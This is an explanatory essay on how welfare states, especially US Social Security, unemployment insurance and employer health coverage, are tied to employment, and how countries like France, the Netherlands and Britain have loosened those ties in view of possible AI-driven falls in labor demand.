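# Designing the Welfare State for an Economy Where Firms Need Few Workers

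## Wages, the welfare state and falling demand for labor

A welfare state is a system by which a government protects its residents against poverty and common risks such as old age, illness, disability and job loss. Every rich country has one, though they differ greatly in size and design. Most took shape in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when nearly every household lived on somebody's wage, and their designers assumed that households would continue to do so. If AI sharply reduced what employers will pay for human work, it would therefore disrupt the welfare state as well as workers' lives.

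Households get money from wages, transfers (government payments such as pensions and child benefits), and property income (interest, dividends, rent and profits). Wages are by far the largest source for most working-age families, while retired people live mainly on transfers and savings. Few people could live on property income. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, according to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on wealth in an automated economy, and in 2022 about 42 percent held no stock. When a family without wealth loses its wages, it has little to fall back on besides transfers and relatives.

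Governments insure people against risks that private companies cover badly, relieve poverty whatever its cause, and provide services, chiefly health care and education, that many families could not buy for themselves. Unemployment is hard to insure privately because the insurer would attract the customers most likely to lose their jobs, and a recession would bring most of the claims at once.

### Three families of benefit, two traditions

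Cash benefits can be contributory, means-tested or universal. Contributory benefits depend on the claimant's record of work or payments. Workers and employers pay part of each wage into a scheme that entitles the worker to a pension or unemployment pay, as with Social Security retirement pensions in the United States. Means-tested benefits, such as food assistance in the United States and Universal Credit in Britain, go only to people whose income or savings fall below a limit. They concentrate money on the poor, but they shrink as the claimant earns more, and the paperwork deters some people who qualify. Universal benefits, such as Sweden's child allowance, go to everyone in a broad group, whatever they earn or own. They are simple to run and miss few people, but they send money to many who do not need it.

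Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and old-age and disability pensions in 1889, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. In the Bismarckian tradition, contributions from wages fund the benefits, which rise with past earnings to preserve a worker's standard of living. Employers and workers often run the insurance funds together. Germany, France, Austria and Belgium still organize much of their social protection this way, though it has always been a poor fit for people without steady jobs.

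William Beveridge, a British economist and civil servant, published his plan in 1942 as *Social Insurance and Allied Services*. He wanted one national scheme that covered the whole population and paid everyone the same flat benefit, just enough to live on. People now use his name for systems that cover all residents and draw on general taxes, like the British health service or Denmark's basic pension, although his own plan kept insurance contributions. One of the plan's stated assumptions was that the state would prevent mass unemployment.

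In practice, countries mix the two. The United States has a Bismarckian pension, means-tested food aid and health insurance that many people get through an employer.

### Labor demand and the division of income

Labor demand is the number of hours of human work that employers want to buy at a given wage. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 hours a week at $30 an hour and, after paying its suppliers, has $50,000 a week to divide between its workers and its owners. The workers receive $30,000, so the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers, is 60 percent. The capital share, the part that goes to owners, is 40 percent. Economists apply the same two terms to whole countries. According to Trammell, the capital share in the developed world has moved between 20 and 40 percent.

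Now the firm buys software that does part of the work. If it sells no more than before, it may need only 700 hours at $30. Total wages then fall to $21,000 and the labor share to 42 percent. But the software may also make the product cheaper and increase sales. If the firm ends up with $80,000 to divide and again needs 1,000 hours, every worker keeps the same job and pay, but the labor share still drops to 37.5 percent. The labor share can therefore fall without wages falling. Policymakers have reason to track both, since people live on wages and many benefits are funded from the wage bill.

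### Three cases

When displacement is temporary, workers who lose their jobs find others at similar pay after some months, or at worst a few years. Unemployment insurance was built for this problem. The state has to replace workers' income for a limited time, maintain their health cover and pension rights in the meantime, and help them retrain or move. It can afford to because most people are still at work. If 5 workers in 100 are out of a job, a benefit worth half the wage costs the other 95 about 2.6 percent of their pay.

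In a lasting decline in demand for labor, many people earn less than they used to, work fewer hours, or never return to work, while others do well. Insurance fits this case badly because the loss doesn't end, and people with little or interrupted employment build up few contributions. If 30 workers in 100 were out of work for good, the same benefit would cost the other 70 about 21 percent of their pay. The state would need to permanently support people with low earnings, including those in work, and provide them with health care and pensions that don't depend on having a good job. Some economists would rather spend the money on creating jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that a tight job market gives workers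 choices and bargaining power that cash payments do not.

Under near-complete automation, machines would do almost all paid work better or more cheaply than people. No working majority would remain to insure an unlucky minority, and a means test would serve no purpose if nearly everyone passed it. Transfers or shares in the ownership of capital would have to replace wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of proposals for such an economy, concludes that only policies reaching the income from capital, including computers and robots, would narrow inequality for long.

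Growiec and colleagues instead distinguish scenarios by technology: AI as a tool people use, full automation of some essential tasks, and full automation of all of them. The middle scenario could lead to either temporary displacement or lasting decline, depending on how easily people move into the remaining tasks. A country could also pass through all three cases in turn, or its regions and age groups could be in different cases at the same time.

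### Employment in 2026

The fullest evidence comes from the United States, where by late 2026 unemployment was low and hiring was weak. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on December 4 that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4.0 percent. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey 2026) attributes this to people leaving the labor force, which counts everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The labor force shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over twelve months while prices rose 3.7 percent.

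Economists read the jobs report differently. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because most people who want work already have it. The labor economist Guy Berger considered it ordinary monthly noise. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), he doubted that the labor force was really shrinking and noted that 80.7 percent of people of prime working age had jobs, the same as a month before. None of this looks like mass displacement, though the unemployment rate would miss people who had given up looking for work.

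A more direct test compares occupations. Researchers rate each one by its exposure to AI, roughly the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If AI were putting many people out of work, unemployment should have risen more among the most exposed workers. In Census Bureau surveys, only 5 percent of firms reported any effect of AI on their headcount, and as many reported gains as losses.

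*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll processor ADP and finds a different pattern among young workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, and they come mostly from firms hiring fewer beginners.

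It is hard to say how much of this gap AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap narrows when they account for education, part of it predates the wide use of generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. SIEPR also notes that two papers found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms. With stricter controls, the decline becomes notable only in 2024, when AI models were also good enough to make the explanation credible. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but perhaps not most of it.

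White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. Irwin and Brown describe a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US, which put white-collar employment 1.5 million jobs below its 2005–2019 trend. The researchers say that high interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring may explain part of the shortfall. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they find that the shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring. This matters because unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job, and graduates who never found one have usually paid nothing into it.

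Headline layoff counts are the weakest of these measures. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with 6.9 million unemployed. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people quit, and it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway but found convenient to blame on AI. Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June in the industries that AI affects. The bank also estimated that construction tied to data centers had run 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

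The number of job cuts blamed on AI varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tallies announced cuts, recorded 38,579 in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. In November it recorded 20,992, or 28 percent of all cuts that month, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the firm's report. Consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI too, whereas earlier it had been mainly technology companies. Yet total announced cuts for the year to November were 692,510, down 41 percent from 2025, Blumenfeld (2026) wrote in *Challenger Report*. Goldman thinks the layoff wave is delayed and expects another year of little hiring and little firing, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*.

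### Will displacement be large?

Both camps accept most of these numbers. They disagree about what happens when AI can do far more than it does now, and much of that disagreement comes down to whether people remain necessary for something important. Growiec and colleagues put this into a formula. Cognitive work *S* combines human work *H* with the work of AI:

$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)\,AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

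The parameter β sets the weight of human work, and ω measures how well AI can substitute for people. When ω is below zero, AI and human work complement each other. When it is between zero and one, AI can replace people outright. Suppose β is one half, AI and human work start out equal, and AI then grows a hundredfold while human work stays the same. If ω is −1, total cognitive work not quite doubles, because human work holds it back, and people's share of the pay for it rises from 50 to 99 percent. If ω is 0.5, cognitive work grows thirtyfold and people's share falls to 9 percent. The same increase in AI can therefore raise or lower workers' share of pay, depending on whether ω is negative or positive.

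Those who expect large displacement think the effect of new machines on wages will reverse. Trammell grants that this has not happened yet, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labor, at least in the United States. Past machines therefore raised wages by making the workers who used them more valuable. But if robots and computers can do the workers' part as well, more capital no longer raises the value of labor, and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. On this argument, automating all work would be so valuable that it is hard to believe nobody will manage it. Others point out that firms are adopting AI unusually fast and that it affects most white-collar occupations at once, which leaves displaced workers fewer other jobs to move to. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that unemployment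 could reach 20 percent.

Earlier waves of technology destroyed occupations, yet total employment grew, which supports those who doubt that demand for labor will fall. Their better argument is that a very fast-growing economy has to sell its output to somebody. Berger (2026) argues in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* that predictions of explosive growth with mass unemployment seldom explain who buys this output or what they want. If buyers spend their gains on things that still need people, demand for labor rises. Trammell accepts that the labor share could go up if labor remains a bottleneck for some important goods and services. The counterargument is that rich owners of capital could do the buying, and that the bottleneck disappears once machines can do the remaining work too.

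Employment figures from 2026 cannot settle this, because only about a quarter of American workplaces used AI, but they do count against the view that large-scale displacement has already begun. Berger is fairly confident that AI will not cause a longer period of unemployment as bad as that of 2009 to 2013. He still expects rapid upheaval in particular occupations, spread over years and probably decades, with falling wages and costly moves for the workers affected. Some of them would be displaced temporarily, while others would face lasting decline.

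## How social insurance is tied to a job

In either kind of displacement, people would lose more than their pay, because in the United States and much of Europe a job also brings insurance. A benefit can depend on employment in four ways. It has a funding tie if the money comes from a tax on wages or from employers' payments for their staff. It has an eligibility tie if claimants must be working now or have worked long enough or recently enough. It has a size tie if the amount depends on what the claimant earned. It has a delivery tie if the employer buys or runs the benefit, in which case workers who leave the firm usually lose it.

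Tying a benefit's eligibility, size or delivery to a job hurts people who lose their jobs, even when everyone else is prospering. Tying its funding to jobs does harm when wages fall across a whole economy, and then it threatens everyone who draws the benefit, including pensioners who stopped work 20 years ago.

### Social Security

Social Security, the federal program of pensions and disability benefits, is tied to employment through its funding, its eligibility rules and the size of its benefits. Employees and employers each pay 6.2 percent of wages up to a yearly limit, which will rise from $184,500 in 2026 to $192,300 in 2027. The program covers about 94 percent of American workers.

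Eligibility for a Social Security pension depends on credits. In 2027 a worker will earn one credit for every $1,970 of pay, up to four a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026). A worker who has earned 40 credits, which takes about ten years, keeps the right to a pension even if they never work again. Someone who stops working with 39 credits gets no pension on their own record.

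To set the amount, the Social Security Administration scales up each past year's pay by the growth in average wages since then. It adds up the best 35 years and divides by 420, the number of months in 35 years. Any missing year counts as zero. A formula then turns this monthly average into a basic benefit *P*:

$$P = 0.90\,A_1 + 0.32\,A_2 + 0.15\,A_3$$

For people who turn 62 in 2027, *A₁* is the part of the average up to $1,340, *A₂* the part between $1,340 and $8,077, and *A₃* anything above that. Low earners therefore get back a larger share of their pay, although high earners get more dollars. For people who turned 62 in 2022, the basic benefit replaced 61 percent of average pay for a low earner, 45 percent for a medium earner and 29 percent for someone who had always earned the taxable maximum. Workers born in 1960 or later receive the full amount if they claim at 67 and 70 percent of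 it at 62.

Disability insurance uses the same formula, averaged over fewer years for younger workers, but eligibility depends more on recent work. Workers aged 31 or over must have earned 20 credits in the ten years before they became disabled. Someone who stops working after a long career therefore keeps their pension entitlement but loses disability cover about five years later.

### Unemployment insurance

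States run unemployment insurance under federal rules, and employers pay for nearly all of it. The federal tax is 0.6 percent of the first $7,000 of each employee's yearly pay, or at most $42 per employee. State taxes raised an estimated $43.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, compared with $7.2 billion from the federal tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). Some states also tax only a small part of each employee's pay. Alabama taxes only the first $8,000, so an employer owes the same for a full-time cashier as for a surgeon at the same tax rate. In such states, revenue depends more on the number of jobs than on wages.

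To qualify for unemployment insurance in the United States, workers must have lost a job through no fault of their own, be looking for another, and have earned enough in the base period, usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. The St. Louis Fed reports that the share of laid-off workers who qualify ranges from 30.5 percent in Alaska to 70.3 percent in New Hampshire, partly because states require very different amounts of past earnings.

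The weekly unemployment payment rises with past pay up to a cap. It averaged $492 in the year to July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, and recipients drew it for about 16 weeks. Most states pay for at most 26 weeks. Alabama currently stops after 14 weeks and Florida after 12, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* Even in a year of low unemployment, 36 percent of recipients used up their entitlement before they found work.

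A permanent federal program can add 13 or 20 weeks of unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high, though it paid no benefits in fiscal year 2025. Congress has also created temporary extra benefits nine times since 1958, always in response to a recession. A slow, lasting fall in demand for labor might never trigger either response, particularly if people stop looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed.

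### Health insurance, injury cover and the tax credit for workers

More than 150 million Americans get health insurance through their own or a relative's employer. During the Second World War, the government capped wages but let firms compete for staff with benefits, and Congress later wrote the favorable tax treatment into law. Employees pay neither income tax nor payroll tax on the premiums their employer pays. A worker who owes 22 percent income tax and 7.65 percent payroll tax keeps about $704 of an extra $1,000 in cash, but gets the full $1,000 if it comes as insurance. This tax exclusion is a large public subsidy that people can get only through a job, and it's worth most to those in high tax brackets. Companies with 50 or more full-time workers also face penalties if they offer no coverage. The receptionist and the manager usually get the same plan, so coverage doesn't increase with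 pay.

Workers' compensation pays for medical care and part of lost wages when employees are hurt at work. State laws require most employers to buy this insurance, though Texas lets private firms opt out. Insurers charge a rate per $100 of payroll, which is higher in dangerous trades. Coverage lasts from the first day of the job to the last, and employees don't need a work record to qualify. The cash benefit is commonly two-thirds of the previous wage, up to a cap.

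The Earned Income Tax Credit pays low-wage workers through the tax system. General revenue funds it, rather than a dedicated payroll tax, but people without earnings get nothing. For a parent of two, the credit is 40 cents per dollar earned until pay reaches roughly $18,000 a year, then stays level and later shrinks as pay rises further. A parent of two who earns $10,000 receives $4,000, while a poorer one who can't find work receives nothing.

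| Institution | Funding tie | Eligibility tie | Size tie | Delivery tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security pension | Yes: payroll contributions | Yes: 40 credits over a lifetime | Yes: best 35 years of pay | No |
| Social Security disability insurance | Yes: payroll contributions | Yes: usually 20 credits in ten years | Yes: past pay | No |
| Unemployment insurance | Yes: employer taxes | Yes: recent pay and a lost job | Yes, up to a cap | No |
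| Employer health insurance | Yes: premiums are part of pay | Yes: a current job, own or a relative's | No | Yes |
| Workers' compensation | Yes: premiums charged on payroll | Yes: employed when injured | Yes for cash, no for medical care | Yes: the employer buys the policy |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | No | Yes: earnings in the same year | Yes: rises with pay, then falls | No |

### The work requirements of 2025

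Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and SNAP, the federal food assistance program, draw on general taxes and base eligibility mainly on income. Americans fall back on them when job-based coverage runs out. A tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025 ties eligibility for both more closely to work.

States previously needed a federal waiver to impose a work rule in Medicaid, according to NACo's *CMS issues new guidance on Medicaid Community Engagement Requirements*, a briefing for county governments. The new rule is national and applies to adults aged 19 to 64 who have Medicaid through the expansion that most states adopted to reach more low-income adults. These nearly 20 million people must show 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work program, or at least half-time study. CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain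 Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary from the federal agency that runs Medicaid, adds that a monthly income of $580, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, also counts, however few hours it took to earn.

The rule exempts people who are pregnant, disabled or medically frail, parents and carers of children under 14 or of disabled people, and several other groups. States may also excuse people in counties where unemployment is at least 8 percent or 1.5 times the national average. That helps in a local slump, but less where people have left the labor force, because the unemployment rate doesn't count them.

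Medicaid work requirements were due to start on January 1, 2027. In November 2026 the Trump administration offered states a grace period (Landi, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, 2026). States that accept must still check whether people comply, but they need not remove anyone before July 2027. They have until December 11 to decide, and by late November about a dozen had said they would use the grace period (ABC News, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*, 2026). Nebraska has applied the requirements since May 2026, and Iowa chose to go ahead on December 1. Supporters want to stop people from getting benefits they don't deserve and to save $300 billion over a decade. Critics expect eligible people to lose cover over paperwork. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are seeking to reverse the changes.

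SNAP already limited healthy adults without children at home to three months of food aid in three years unless they worked or trained. The 2025 law extended this rule to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 to 17. The number of people on SNAP fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, a 14 percent drop that was far faster than the Congressional Budget Office had forecast. Blake (2026) reported in *SNAP tracker map shows states where most people lost food assistance* that the number is now at its lowest in 17 years. Arizona's count fell by 43 percent between July 2025 and October 2026.

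It is uncertain how much of the decline came from the work rule, because the law changed other eligibility rules and the program's administration at the same time. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group critical of the law, argues that a better job market is an unlikely cause, since unemployment stayed near 4 percent throughout, while the administration disputes that the law explains the decline (Castro 2026, *Millions of children lose SNAP benefits as Medicaid changes loom*). Arizona officials blamed their own trouble carrying out the new requirements. An estimated 2 million of the people who left SNAP were children, who don't have to work but lose out when a parent fails the work test.

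### Fifteen years of work, then none

Consider a single woman without children who starts work in January 2012, at 25, and earns $60,000 a year in today's wages, close to the median for a full-time worker. Her employer lays her off on December 31, 2026, when she is 40, and she never finds another job.

She loses her health insurance first, either immediately or at the end of the month. The federal law COBRA lets her stay on her employer's plan for 18 months, until the end of June 2028, but she must pay the whole premium plus a 2 percent fee. The total is likely to be $800 a month or more for one person. Her workers' compensation coverage ends with the job. She never qualified for the Earned Income Tax Credit, because her pay was too high before she lost the job and is zero afterwards.

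Her unemployment pay begins in January 2027. At the national average of $492 a week, it replaces 43 percent of her old wage, and the health premium would take more than a third of the benefit. In a state that pays for 26 weeks, her benefits end in early July, after she has received about $12,800. Under the caps and formula in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026), she would get $275 a week for 14 weeks in Alabama, or $3,850 in all. She must work again before she can make another claim.

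With no income from July 2027, she qualifies for Medicaid in the 40 states that have fully adopted the expansion. States using the grace period must start enforcing the work rule that same month. New applicants must show that they met the rule for at least one month before applying, so she would need 80 hours of volunteering or similar activity in June. If she doesn't meet the rule, the 2025 law also bars her from subsidized private insurance. In Texas, Florida, Alabama and four other states, she doesn't qualify for Medicaid, and she gets no subsidy for private insurance because her income is below the poverty line. Her SNAP benefits stop after three months unless she meets that program's own work rule.

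Disability cover lasts longer. In the last quarter of 2031 she still has 20 credits from the previous ten years, and she would receive about $2,040 a month if illness left her unable to work. From January 2032 she has only 19, and the same illness would leave her with Supplemental Security Income, a means-tested payment of roughly $1,000 a month for people with almost no savings.

Her pension never lapses, because she earned 60 credits in 15 years and needed only 40. Her pay averages $2,142 a month over the 35 years that count, 20 of them as zeros, and the 2027 formula turns that into a pension of $1,462 a month at age 67. With 35 years at the same wage, she would have had $2,377. She gets 62 percent of that pension for 43 percent of the working years because the formula replaces a larger share of low lifetime earnings. If she needs the money at 62, in 2048, she gets $1,023 a month, which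 is below the poverty line. These amounts assume that Congress fixes the program's finances. Otherwise, the pension fund runs out in 2032 and can then pay only about 78 percent of the benefits set by the formula.

Between the summer of 2027 and 2048, she has no federal cash benefit unless she becomes disabled. The insurance works reasonably well for old age and for a few months between jobs, but it provides almost nothing for the 21 years in the middle. If she had lost her job after nine years instead of fifteen, she would have had 36 credits, too few for a pension of her own.

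### People already outside

These gaps already affect Americans who leave work to look after children or sick relatives. They get no Social Security credits for this care, and if they end up with fewer than 35 years of pay, each missing year lowers their pension. The Congressional Research Service calculated that losing the seven best-paid years of a 41-year career cuts a medium earner's basic benefit by 9.8 percent. Among people who retired between 2017 and 2022, 69.7 percent of women and 42.6 percent of men had average earnings below the medium earner's. A married carer can claim up to half of a spouse's basic benefit, but that benefit depends on the spouse's job instead of her own.

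Gig workers, such as drivers whom a ride-hailing app treats as independent contractors, are partly covered. They pay both the worker's and the employer's share of Social Security taxes, which earns them pension and disability credits. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Compensation, Strikes and Lockouts in 2025* (2026), unemployment insurance counts only wages from jobs on which an employer pays the unemployment tax. This generally excludes the self-employed. Most gig workers also lack workers' compensation and employer health insurance. During the pandemic, Congress paid them unemployment benefits out of general taxes, but that program expired in September 2021.

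### Germany, Britain and Denmark

Labor income is the main source of money for social protection in most of the OECD's 38 member countries, which are mostly rich, according to its *Financing of Social Protection* (2026). This reliance on labor income is easier to see in some kinds of tax than in others. The latest complete figures are for 2023 and come from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). The last column multiplies each country's share by its total tax revenue, except for the average, which the OECD publishes.

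| | Social contributions, % of tax revenue | Personal income tax, % of tax revenue | All taxes, % of GDP | Social contributions, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 38.4 | 26.4 | 37.3 | 14.3 |
| United States | 23.5 | 40.0 | 25.6 | 6.0 |
| United Kingdom | 19.1 | 30.2 | 35.0 | 6.7 |
| Denmark | 0.2 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| OECD average | 25.5 | 23.7 | 33.7 | 8.8 |

The average has nearly doubled from 4.5 percent of GDP in 1965. The American figure understates how much the country relies on jobs because it excludes premiums for employer health insurance, which aren't taxes.

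On paper, Germany ties social insurance to work most closely. Contributions fund pensions, health insurance and unemployment pay. A year at average pay earns one pension point, so 15 years bring 43 percent of the pension that 35 years would. Unlike the American formula, the German one does not favor low earners. The laid-off woman would get 60 percent of her net wage for a year, then means-tested support paid from taxes if her savings were low. The job center would pay her health contributions, so she would stay insured.

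Britain's health service treats residents whether or not they work, but the state pension still depends on National Insurance, the British payroll contribution. The full flat amount requires 35 years of contributions. The state also credits people with years in which they claim Universal Credit or look after young children, and someone could reach a full pension through these credits. Funding has recently become more closely tied to jobs. Britain's tax wedge, the gap between what an employer pays and what a worker takes home, grew by 2.45 percentage points in 2025 for a single person on average pay. This was the largest rise in the OECD and was partly due to higher employer contributions, according to the OECD's *Taxing Wages 2026* (2026).

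In Denmark the basic pension depends on years of residence, and health care is open to all residents, so the woman would lose neither. Yet the money for Danish benefits still comes largely from work. The state levies 8 percent of gross pay as a "labor market contribution", which the OECD counts as an income tax. A fall in wages would shrink that revenue, just as it would shrink German contributions. Unemployment insurance is voluntary, requires recent earnings and runs out after about two years. Most Danes also build up a second pension through their employer under a collective agreement, and those contributions stop when the job ends.

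## Ways to separate benefits from employment

Denmark provides health care to every resident but still funds it largely through taxes on wages. Governments that have separated benefits from employment have usually done so only partly, removing one link and keeping the others. Their aim was to cover more people or make hiring cheaper, long before AI was a concern.

### Funding: the French levy on income

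In 1981, payroll contributions made up 82 percent of the revenue of France's social security funds. They raised the cost of hiring, while people who lived on dividends or rent contributed very little. In 1991 France introduced the *contribution sociale généralisée* (CSG), a levy on nearly all personal income, including pensions, unemployment pay, interest and dividends. It began at 1.1 percent. Later governments raised it in steps, usually while lowering payroll contributions, and the rate on earnings is now 9.2 percent. By 2024, payroll contributions made up 54 percent of the funds' revenue and the CSG 20 percent, according to the French government's 2026 evaluation of how it finances social security.

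In 2018 the French government abolished employees' contributions for health insurance (0.75 percent of pay) and unemployment insurance (2.4 percent), and raised the CSG by 1.7 points. Employees gained 1.45 percent of pay, or about €260 a year at the minimum wage, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. Pensioners did not pay these contributions, so a retired person with a taxable pension of €2,000 a month paid €34 more each month. Biotteau, Fredon and colleagues (2019), in *Les personnes les plus aisées sont celles qui bénéficient le plus*, found that the change mainly benefited people in work and left pensioners worse off. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, objected that nobody had compensated pensioners. In December 2018, during the yellow-vest protests, the government promised to restore the old rate of 6.6 percent for half of the pensioners affected. Other countries that shift funding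 from wages to all income can expect similar objections from pensioners, who gain nothing from lower contributions.

France's CSG made the funding of benefits less dependent on wages, but did not end that dependence. It raised €152.4 billion in 2024, with 70.3 percent coming from earnings, 17.8 percent from pensions and other replacement income, and only 11.5 percent from capital, according to *Le financement de la protection sociale en 2024* (2025), a report from Drees, the social ministries' statistics office. If total wages fell by a fifth and other incomes stayed the same, a pure payroll contribution would lose 20 percent of its revenue and the CSG would lose 14 percent. France's basic social security schemes still drew 81.5 percent of their revenue from earned income in 2025, down from an average of 88.8 percent between 2002 and 2018. Most of the drop came from value-added tax, which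 the government assigned to health insurance in 2019.

France has cut employer contributions much further for low-paid jobs. Employers with more than 50 staff paid contributions worth 44.5 percent of a minimum-wage worker's gross pay in 1986, and pay 6 percent in 2026. These and other exemptions cost €86.8 billion in 2025, and the state replaces nearly all of the money from taxes. Employers still want further cuts. *Réforme du financement de la sécurité sociale* (2026), from Medef, the main employers' federation, points out that when payroll contributions fund social protection, an aging population both raises spending and reduces revenue. A fall in demand for labor would also reduce revenue.

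### Eligibility: residence instead of a work record

Unlike most contributions, the CSG doesn't earn the payer a right to benefits, which made it a natural way to fund benefits that go to everyone. French health insurance originally covered workers and their dependents, and people without steady jobs had to rely on local assistance or buy cover. A law that took effect in 2000 opened the system to residents who had no other cover. Since 2016, every adult who works in France or has settled there has had health insurance in their own right, usually after three months' residence. Payments that replace wages during illness still require recent work. Payroll contributions now supply 38 percent of the revenue for health insurance, compared with 92 percent for insurance against accidents at work.

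Several countries pay pensions on the same principle.

| | Residence needed for a full basic pension | Shorter residence | Amount | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The 50 years before pension age | 2 percent less for each missing year | Flat, linked to the minimum wage | A levy on residents' income, topped up from general taxes |
| Denmark | Nine-tenths of the years between 15 and pension age | Proportionally less | Flat, plus a supplement that shrinks with other income | General taxes |
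| New Zealand | 10 years after age 20, rising gradually to 20, with 5 after age 50 | No pension, unless a treaty with another country applies | Flat, about two-thirds of the average after-tax wage for a couple | General taxes |

A woman who worked from 25 until she was laid off at 40 would get a full Dutch basic pension, the same as a neighbor who worked to 67. Under the American formula, she would get 62 percent of the pension she would have earned over a 35-year career.

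The hardest part of such a switch is deciding how to treat people who have already paid in, or who never had the chance to. When the Dutch pension began in 1957, the government paid it at once to people already 65 and treated most older residents as though they had always been insured. It could do this because the scheme was pay-as-you-go, meaning that working people's levies went straight to pensioners.

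New Zealand found it easier to switch to a universal pension because its contributory scheme was so new that few people had anything to lose. A Labour government launched the scheme in 1975, and the National government elected later that year scrapped it, refunded the contributions and introduced a universal pension in 1977. The new pension started at age 60 and soon paid a couple 80 percent of the average wage, which was more than the country would pay for. Later governments recovered part of it from pensioners with other income between 1985 and 1998 and raised the age to 65. The United States would have to honor about 90 years of accumulated Social Security rights while it paid for any replacement.

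Residence rules can exclude migrants or reduce their benefits. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief on basic income and job guarantees, warns that such rules might exclude more people than work-history rules do. Someone who moves to the Netherlands at 37 gets 60 percent of the basic pension. Once New Zealand's 20-year residence rule is fully in force, someone who moves there at 50 will have to wait until 70 for a pension, whereas ten years of work would be enough to qualify in the United States.

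### Size: flat amounts and credited years

Governments can weaken the link between past pay and benefits by paying everyone the same, or by crediting people for years in which they did not earn. Britain has done both. Until 2016 it paid a basic pension plus an addition that depended on earnings. People who reach pension age now get a flat amount, £241.30 a week in 2026–27 for a full record. For the transition, officials converted each person's past contributions into a starting amount, and let people whose starting amount exceeded the new flat rate keep the excess. Pay from before 2016 will therefore affect British pensions into the 2060s.

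Germany keeps its earnings-related formula but gives a parent up to three years of pension points for each child, as if they had earned the average wage. With two children, 15 years of work at average pay count as 21. In France, the family benefits fund pays pension contributions for some parents who stay at home. Such credits cover only the reasons for not working that the government accepts. Nearly every government that gives credits accepts care of small children, while a lack of jobs in one's trade usually counts only for as long as the person stays registered as unemployed. If governments accepted every reason, the contribution record would in effect measure years of residence, but with more paperwork than a residence test.

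Flat benefits protect low earners better than middle earners. A basic pension that matches a cleaner's wage would replace only a fraction of an engineer's, so the Netherlands and Denmark also rely on employer pensions, and New Zealand on workplace savings accounts. These additional pensions depend on having a job, so ending the link between work history and pension size in the public system can move that link into the private one.

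### Delivery: cover that moves with the worker

Portable benefits are accounts or insurance that belong to workers and stay with them when they change employers, with each employer contributing in proportion to hours or pay. American construction unions and employers have run joint health and pension funds this way for decades because construction workers often change contractors. New York's Black Car Fund provides workers' compensation to car-service drivers and collects a small surcharge on each fare. In 2023 Utah let companies pay into such accounts for independent contractors without those payments making them the contractors' legal employer.

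The amounts for gig workers are small so far. In a pilot that began in Pennsylvania in 2024, the delivery company DoorDash contributed an amount equal to 4 percent of couriers' earnings before tips to an account. A courier who earned $20,000 a year before tips would receive $800, about one month's premium for the laid-off woman's health plan. Portable benefits solve the problem for people who work for many firms but do little for people without work, because companies contribute only while people are earning.

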